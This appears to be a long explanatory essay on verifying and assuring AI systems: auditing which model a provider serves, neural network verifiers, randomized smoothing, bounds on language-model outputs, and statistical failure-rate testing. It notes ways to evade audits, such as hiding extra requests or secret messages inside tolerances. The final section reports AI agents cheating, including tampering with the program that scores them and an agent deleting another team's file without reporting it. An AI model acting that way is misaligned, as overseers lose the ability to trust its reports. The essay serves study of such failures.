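Someone who pays for access to a large model cannot see which model answers. A provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model or a *quantised* version, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those of the published versions.

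If inference is exactly reproducible, an auditor can check an output simply by running the same request on the claimed model and comparing the two outputs byte by byte. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built on this idea, in which one honest rerun is enough to expose a false answer.

The provider does not need a deterministic serving mode for this. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that an auditor can reproduce ordinary inference exactly, rounding errors included, from a record of:

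- the type of processor
- the exact model weights
- how the provider divided the work among processors
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step.

Normally only the batch size changes while the server runs, so the provider has to log one extra number per step, or a little more if the server mixes prompt reading and text generation in the same step. The method fails for the few routines in which cores add results in the order they finish.

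The auditor doesn't need the same kind of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small Qwen model. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, did the same for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. Imitating a GPU this way is slow, so the auditor would check a random sample of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however many millions of records the provider holds.

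Batch-dependent rounding can be useful in this kind of audit. Suppose a government has agreed to limit its use of AI but secretly adds extra requests to its declared batches. On ordinary software, the larger batch will often change the rounding of the declared answers, and the auditor will find a mismatch. Batch-invariant software produces the same declared answers with or without the extra requests, so the auditor can't detect them from those answers. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might even require operators to use software whose outputs depend on the quantity that inspectors want to check.

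### Checking with a tolerance

Auditors can also check a provider without reproducing its output exactly. The method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on the seed fixing nearly all of the randomness. In the version tested, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recalculate these totals and should nearly always pick the same token. In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched.

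Suppose the auditor's total for "approve" is 8.31 and the provider returned "refuse". Rounding could easily explain the mismatch if the auditor's total for "refuse" is 8.30, but is unlikely to if it is 6.30. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines known to run the model correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random sample from a dishonest provider looks more suspicious than a random sample from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With 300 tokens, the method detected a model quantised to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. For one model, near-perfect detection with false alarms below 1 per cent took about 1,000 tokens.

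If the provider also sends a compressed record of the network's internal activity, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. But this record shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could produce the text some other way and then run the model on it to create the record.

The tolerance leaves room for small deviations. Karvonen and colleagues raised one model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, from 1.0 to 1.1. When their honest samples came from several kinds of hardware, the basic method detected the change with an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Cankaya objects that a determined cheat can exploit tolerances, for instance by sending secret messages through the choice between two acceptable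 tokens.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered the same Llama model. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. The method can detect that a provider departed from the expected setup, but this does not show that the model got worse. The audit used a temperature of zero, where the seed does not matter, so a company could have passed by serving the proper model only at that setting.

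The auditor also needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. An auditor who has only text gets less reliable results. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier recognised quantised versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model.

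A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran particular weights while keeping them secret. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system can produce such a proof in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covers a single pass through the network, and Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

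### The same wrong answer every time

These checks show which model ran, but not whether its answers are good. Even a server that always returned the same meaningless token would be deterministic by Qin and colleagues' definition.

A reproducible model can also change its answer when someone rephrases the question. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a small Llama model had to count repeated items. The right answer was 10. The model answered 14 with the original instruction, 8 with two other wordings, and 10 with two more. A reproducible server would return the same answer to each wording every time, but the answers to three of the five wordings would still be wrong.

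The effect also occurs beyond small models and counting tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. It then had another model reword the instructions in three ways that were meant to be equivalent, with the same categories and thresholds. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the new labels agreed with the originals 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary run-to-run variation, and on a finer scale nearly all the labels moved by at most one step.

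Rewording can distort test scores too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rephrasing only the correct option in multiple-choice questions raised the scores of large open models by 5 to 9 points.

Some behaviour is more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes choices such as whether to rescue an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat from the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it chose the living creature. But these are averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

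Changes in server load altered 2.5 per cent of final answers in the maths experiment, while rewordings altered 11 to 16 per cent of labels in the automation study. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that inference can be made reproducible without removing the larger source of variation, which is the wording of the prompt.

### What this means for the case for determinism

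The practical arguments for determinism are sound. Engineers can replay failures that depend on server load, and auditors can reproduce an output exactly and so catch deviations they would miss if they allowed a tolerance. Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2025, at least for operators who can tune their own servers.

However, these arguments support being able to replay a run, and a good record is enough for that, as with the car that records its random draws. For a language model on ordinary serving software, the record must also include the batch sizes.

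The claim in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that nobody can verify behaviour without reproducibility is too strong. Karvonen and colleagues detected quantised models despite differences in rounding, and the maths experiment gave nearly the same accuracy at every load. But the detection method works so well because the auditor knows the seed. Checks that ignore the seed are easier to fool. In one test, a provider with a quantised model could escape detection by adjusting the temperature. Reproducing most of the process therefore makes verification much easier, even if the last few bits differ.

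The evidence does not support the idea that repeatable outputs make a model safe to rely on. An engineer can replay a run to see where the refund agent went wrong, but to find out how it would answer a differently worded complaint, the engineer has to run the new wording or prove a property of the network that covers both wordings.

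## What can be proved about a learned component?

Testing can't tell an engineer how a network treats inputs that nobody has tried, but a proof sometimes can. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs automatically. They take a trained network with fixed weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the task formally. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and S the set of unacceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that

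$$f(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A verifier can find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X that gives an unacceptable output), or run out of time.

### A proof by intervals

Consider a network with two inputs and one artificial neuron. The neuron subtracts the second input from the first and replaces any negative result with zero, and the output doubles what remains:

$$h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h.$$

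Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification requires y to be above 0.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both bounds are positive, so h lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and y lies between 0.6 and 1.4. The network therefore meets the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

If the specification had required y to be above 0.7, the same calculation would have led to a counterexample, since inputs of 0.9 and 0.6 give an output of 0.6.

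### Why the bounds loosen

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for this network, but its bounds are usually too wide. Suppose another network computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ from the same inputs, then outputs b − a. The output is 2x₂, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic puts a between 0.3 and 0.7 and b between 1.3 and 1.7, so it puts b − a between 0.6 and 1.4, a range twice as wide as the true one. An output of 0.6 would require x₁ to be 1.1 in a and 0.9 in b.

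These errors compound from layer to layer. If each layer doubles the width of the range, ten layers make it about 1,000 times too wide, and the verifier can no longer prove anything useful.

Better verifiers keep track of where the variation comes from. They might write the inputs as x₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then

$$b - a = (1.5 + 0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2) - (0.5 + 0.1e_1 - 0.1e_2) = 1 + 0.2e_2.$$

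The e₁ terms cancel, leaving the correct range of 0.8 to 1.2. A set of values written this way is a *zonotope*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions.

Zonotopes are exact for addition and multiplication by constants, but not for a neuron whose input could be positive or negative. Such a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, and no single straight line fits both parts. The verifier can allow a margin of error around a line, which loosens the bounds, or it can split the problem into two cases. If 30 neurons need splitting, there may be 2³⁰ cases, over a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually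 sound but incomplete, which means that their proofs are correct but they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled only 56 fewer. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

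The winner's results on five groups of problems show the range of sizes and properties:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Rules about the advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples, none unsettled |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions over the whole range of states | 6 proofs, 6 counterexamples, none unsettled |
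| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings | 418 proofs, 662 counterexamples, none unsettled |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if one, several or all pixel values change slightly | 18 proofs, none unsettled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proofs, 77 unsettled |

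The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG-16 property. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply quantities that each depend on the input, which is harder to bound than addition. The transformer problems were also harder because their designers had removed the easy ones.

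The proofs that cover a whole range of operating conditions are for small networks with few inputs. The control systems, for instance, have between two and six state variables. For image classifiers, a typical proof covers only tiny changes to one photograph. An engineer might prove that a network's label for a photograph of a lorry stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255. That proof doesn't cover a different photograph or show that the label is correct.

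The sentence classifiers come closest to the problem of reworded prompts. Their designers reworded questions such as whether a chatbot is human, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew a box around the lists for each question. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording might fall outside the box. If the proof fails because the classifier is wrong at some point in the box, that point might not correspond to any sentence.

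Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0 per cent of the images that the correct label would not change if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. Another, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

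### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs that can have bugs. The competition penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN for one. The organisers usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, including the 77 that the winner left unsettled. The designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, so we can't tell from the scores whether ACT was right. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

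Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the deployed network rounds its arithmetic. This is harmless in the two-input example, where the output is at least 0.6 and the limit is 0.5. But if the smallest output were 0.5000001, rounding could push the real network's output below the limit. The organisers now check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, which makes borderline results reproducible, but they acknowledge that the results still depend on that software.

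### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Engineers can add randomness to a network's input instead of analysing the network neuron by neuron. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a precise guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

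The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

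The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. Changing the image by a distance d shifts the distribution of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. Whatever the network does, the leading answer's probability, initially Φ(1.28) = 0.9, remains at least Φ(1.28 − d/σ). If d is 0.3, that probability is at least 0.75. If d is 0.64, it could fall to 0.5, and the runner-up could become equally likely.

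The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 could be a change of 0.64 to one value. It could also be a change of about 0.0016 to each of the 150,528 values in an image of the size VGG-16 uses, which is less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale.

Engineers have to estimate p_A by sampling. If the network answers "lorry" on all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, because 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.23. Even 100,000 copies with the same answer would raise it only to about 1.9. The result is a statistical guarantee of the kind Bensalem and colleagues favour.

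More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also causes the network to make more mistakes. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly, so developers had to train one specially. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training from scratch.

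Randomized smoothing shows that randomness does not always make verification harder. It only requires running the network, so it works on networks far too large for neuron-by-neuron proofs, although each answer may take thousands of runs. Fixing the seed would make the answers repeatable, but an attacker who knew the seed could look for an image on which that particular noise makes the vote come out wrong.

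### Bounding what a language model will say

Neuron-by-neuron proofs have made little progress on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes sound bounds for the attention step in early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Recent open models can be hundreds of times larger, and a useful proof would have to cover all their layers.

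BEAVER, a verifier from the University of Illinois (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), calculates upper and lower bounds on the chance that a model's reply to a given prompt meets a specification. It does this by running the model and adding up the probabilities of its possible replies.

Suppose a user asks a model for a customer's email address, which the specification forbids it to reveal. The model starts its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "It's" with probability 0.2, and something else with probability 0.1. BEAVER always explores the most likely unresolved reply, so it runs the model on "Sorry". The model ends the reply there with probability 0.9, so this acceptable reply has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. BEAVER then runs the model on "It's" and finds that the address comes next with probability 0.75. Nothing the model adds can undo the leak, so all replies that begin this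 way are unacceptable, and their total probability is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

At any stage, the probability P of an acceptable reply satisfies

$$\sum_{\text{known acceptable}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{known unacceptable}} \mu(s),$$

where μ(s) is the probability of reply s. After three runs of the model, P lies between 0.63 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if P is at least 0.9 and risky if it is lower, so BEAVER has already proved this one risky. They also prove that exploring the likeliest reply first is the most efficient order. No method that extends one partial reply at a time can resolve every reply above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

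A revised version of the BEAVER paper reports tests of five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts include instructions meant to make the model leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text, and a fixed program judges the replies. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe for Llama 3.3 70B, and 54 risky and 142 safe for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

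BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples whole replies. The comparison favours BEAVER because the sampling method also had to prove its results and could count only the probabilities of the exact replies it had sampled. On the toxicity task, it could sample at least 78 replies per prompt. If 40 of 78 replies were toxic, a standard statistical test would show almost beyond doubt that the true rate was above 10 per cent.

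The bounds are also wide. On the toxicity task, BEAVER left an average of 21 to 39 per cent of the probability unresolved, depending on the model. It can often prove that a model misbehaves frequently, but not that misbehaviour is very rare, and even a prompt it proves safe may produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten.

BEAVER's method imposes other restrictions. It needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. The tests capped replies at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity, because the number of likely replies grows quickly with length. Each bound applies only to one prompt at one temperature setting.

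Wadhwa and colleagues combine the bounds with sampling to cover more than individual prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of adversarial prompts about email addresses. For each model, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the whole set was risky. Each prompt's result is certain, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the random choice of prompts.

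The tests also included two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. A guard that approved answers based only on the reasoning would miss these risky answers.

### Model-checking a language model's decisions

If a language model chooses actions, engineers can check its choices with the method from the corridor example. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this for any task that can be described as a Markov decision process. The tool turns the current state into a prompt, reads an action from the model's reply and records every state that the action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear,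 and then a model checker called Storm calculates the exact probability of failure.

Gross and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three small tasks. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes, and slips sideways on two moves out of three. Four of the models had a 96 to 98 per cent chance of falling into a hole. A small network trained on the task by reinforcement learning had an 18 per cent chance.

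The fifth model, Mistral 7B, met the specification, which forbade falling in but didn't require the agent to reach the goal. It had no chance of falling in, but it could reach only four squares, and the goal was six moves away. These numbers fit a model that always tries to move up and so slides back and forth along the top row.

In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. The largest completed check covered 691 states in a simulated stock market. On that task, one model that reasons at length before answering had not finished after five hours.

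Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that each model always chose the same action in the same state, because the software they used did not give access to the token probabilities. They suggest that a checker with those probabilities could handle a model that chooses at random, so this kind of proof does not require determinism.

A more serious restriction is that the model has no memory. It receives only the current state, so the tool needs one prompt per state. If the agent remembered its whole route across the lake, the tool would need one prompt per route. With three possible results per move, there could be as many as 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) routes of 20 moves. The number of prompts would be far larger for a customer-support agent, because its next action can depend on everything the customer has written. Even for a task without memory, the proof holds only for the exact wording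 of the prompts, so an engineer who rewrites the instructions has to run the check again.

### Properties that remain out of reach

No current method can prove that a large language model will behave acceptably on every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier may have to try every prompt if it treats the model as a black box, and there are far too many. The paper instead restricts the claim to a set of prompts with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as all strings that match a formal pattern.

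Developers could instead limit how sharply a network's output can change anywhere, so that similar inputs must give similar outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives several reasons why this suits language models badly. The limit applies to the numbers that encode words, and two sentences can have similar numbers but opposite meanings. The limits also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers can enlarge a difference by up to 50%, the whole network can enlarge it by a factor of up to about 190,000. Much tighter limits would stop the model from attending to one word and ignoring the rest, which it needs to do for many tasks.

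Many other properties concern a set of inputs that nobody can define, such as all images that contain a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues observe that people use machine learning in critical systems partly because they can't program the function. If engineers had an exact definition of a pedestrian that a computer could apply to an image, they might not need the network.

In one group of competition problems, a generator network produces small images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to determine whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The generator has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, so the verifier can check small ranges of these inputs instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover only images that the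 generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real road images resemble them.

A definition of acceptable output can be just as hard to write. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that no program can correctly decide whether any given piece of code is secure. They used published rules that flag known insecure patterns, so code that passes may still have a flaw the rules don't describe.

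## How rare a failure can be shown to be?

When engineers can't prove a property of a learned component, they can still run the component many times and count the failures. Whether this is enough depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, an engineer can rule out any value of p that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

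$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1 per cent. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

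*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95 per cent confidence" in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free test run would have had at most a 5 per cent chance. This is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound. If a company tests 100 agents that are all slightly worse than the bound, about five will still pass. Bayesian methods do give the probability that the rate is below the bound, but the engineer first has to say how likely each failure rate was before the tests.

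### What counts as a test

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that valid statistical testing is very demanding, even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000. The tests have to be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, so a thousand messages that an engineer made up are weak evidence about what customers will write. If a refund agent is deterministic, sending it the same message 1,000 times amounts to one test. If its answers vary, the repeats show how often it mishandles that message, but not how it handles others.

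Testing also depends on recognising failures when they occur. If a judge misses half of them, the bound after n apparently clean tests is 6/n instead of 3/n. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to detect cheating by AI agents during its evaluations. It checked the model against known examples of cheating, but the model may still miss some, so the institute treats its published cheating rates as lower limits.

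Finally, future use has to resemble the tests. The refund program that fails on orders combining a gift card with a discount code has a 61 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests while such orders are rare. If it passed, the engineer would correctly conclude that its failure rate was below 0.3 per cent, but the rate rises to 2 per cent after the shop emails out its discount codes. Running time can matter too. A counter that overflows after 5,000 hours of continuous running will not overflow in 1,000 tests of an hour each.

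Software updates raise the same difficulty, because the old tests were run on a different program. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on using evidence gathered before a change. Their argument assumes that the change improved the software, and anyone who uses the argument has to justify that assumption.

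### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of a given type. All the aircraft of a modern type may together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a failure rate of about one in a billion hours.

They also give a rule for predicting from a clean record. Without other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of n more clean hours is then

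$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

A system would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years, to have even odds of running another billion hours without failing. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Under the 3/n bound, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours.

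Bloomfield and Rushby attach rough failure rates to four levels of assurance. Treating these as rates per hour, the bound gives the following test times:

| Level of assurance | Highest failure rate | Clean hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 days |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342 years |
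| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 342,000 years |

Testing can therefore support a claim at the first two levels, if it meets the conditions above. At the third level, engineers need a proof or some other analysis of the design, and tests mainly check the assumptions behind it. Where engineers cannot analyse the design, as with many AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby rely instead on architectural measures, such as a guard.

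Self-driving cars may belong at the third level. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a car ten times safer would have about one. Under the 3/n bound, showing this would take three billion miles without a fatal accident. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, argued that ten times safer is "nowhere near good enough", because Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

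### Starting with some confidence

Regulators approve airliners because engineers also study the design and the code until they are confident that the software has few faults or none. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves.

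*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this kind of confidence with test results. Suppose engineers believe with probability q that a program has no faults. They don't have to say how often it would fail if it did have some, because the method assumes whichever failure rate p gives the worst answer. After n clean hours, the chance of m more is at least

$$\min_p \; \frac{q + (1-q)(1-p)^{n+m}}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^{n}}.$$

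With q at 95 per cent and m ten times n, this comes to about 96 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby state the result as a rule that n clean hours make another 10n likely. Without the initial confidence, the assumption that gave even odds of n more clean hours gives only a one in 11 chance of 10n more.

The 96 per cent comes mostly from the engineers' initial 95 per cent confidence. If they had been only 50 per cent confident, the figure would be about 60 per cent. The tests mainly rule out frequent failures. Before any tests, the worst case is a 5 per cent chance that the program fails every time. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about one in 53,000.

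This version of the method doesn't suit self-driving car software, because nobody can expect such software to be free of faults, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out. Engineers need to start from a weaker belief. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

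Suppose this assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100. The most pessimistic assumption that fits the starting belief is that the rate is exactly one in 1,000 if the assessor is right, and just over one in 100 if not. Under that assumption, 173 clean tests are enough, whereas the ordinary bound requires 299. An assessor who started out 90 per cent confident in that belief would need 83.

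The benefit disappears if the target rate is close to the rate in the starting belief. For a target of one in 500, the assessor who started at 80 per cent confidence would need 1,556 clean tests, slightly more than the 1,497 that the ordinary bound requires. If the target were one in 1,000, the same as the rate in the starting belief, no number of clean tests would raise the assessor's confidence above 80 per cent, because tests cannot distinguish a rate just below the target from one just above it.

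*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high initial confidence could reduce the road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. Justifying that confidence is hard, but experience with earlier, similar systems can help where engineers can't justify it from the design.

### Building up confidence year by year

If only a few copies of a new system go into service, an operator may need confidence for just 100,000 hours in the first year, rather than a billion. By the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing would provide that confidence, and ten copies could complete those hours in six weeks. If the fleet then operates without failure for the first year, that record supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. A fleet that grew as fast as the tenfold rule allowed would pass a billion hours in its fifth year.

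Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. The arithmetic supports his objection. With no initial confidence in the cars' safety, the chance of doubling a clean record without a failure is about 50 per cent, and the chance of five doublings in a row is about 3 per cent. A company that expanded in this way would be putting more people at risk to find out whether its cars were safe.

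According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence in the system. If we are 95 per cent confident that the software has no faults, the chance that it ever fails is at most 5 per cent, however large the fleet becomes.

Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but argue that it is ethical, because the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimate. Their argument is convincing for software that engineers have analysed thoroughly. For a network, the claim that the initial risk is tolerable needs other support, such as a guard or a long period with human safety drivers.

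If the software fails in service, it evidently had a fault, so the argument from faultlessness no longer holds, but the system need not be withdrawn. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating meanwhile. Bishop and colleagues have also worked out how to deploy self-driving cars in stages, limiting early exposure according to how confident the operator can be about the next stretch of driving.

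### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents are still at the low end of the scale. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

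OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 8.0 to 19.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 models. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate is eight times the one in 1,000 that counts as weak assurance.

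Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. That is plenty to distinguish a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent from one of 62.8 per cent, but not to show that cheating is rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If an agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the repeats would add nothing, and never cheating in the 25 scenarios would show only that its cheating rate was below about 11 per cent. Gray Swan also chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what any particular customer will ask an agent to do.

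### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much more data. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are 0.67 and 3.77.

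The company's percentages imply three serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The 7.8/n bound for three failures puts the true rate below about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

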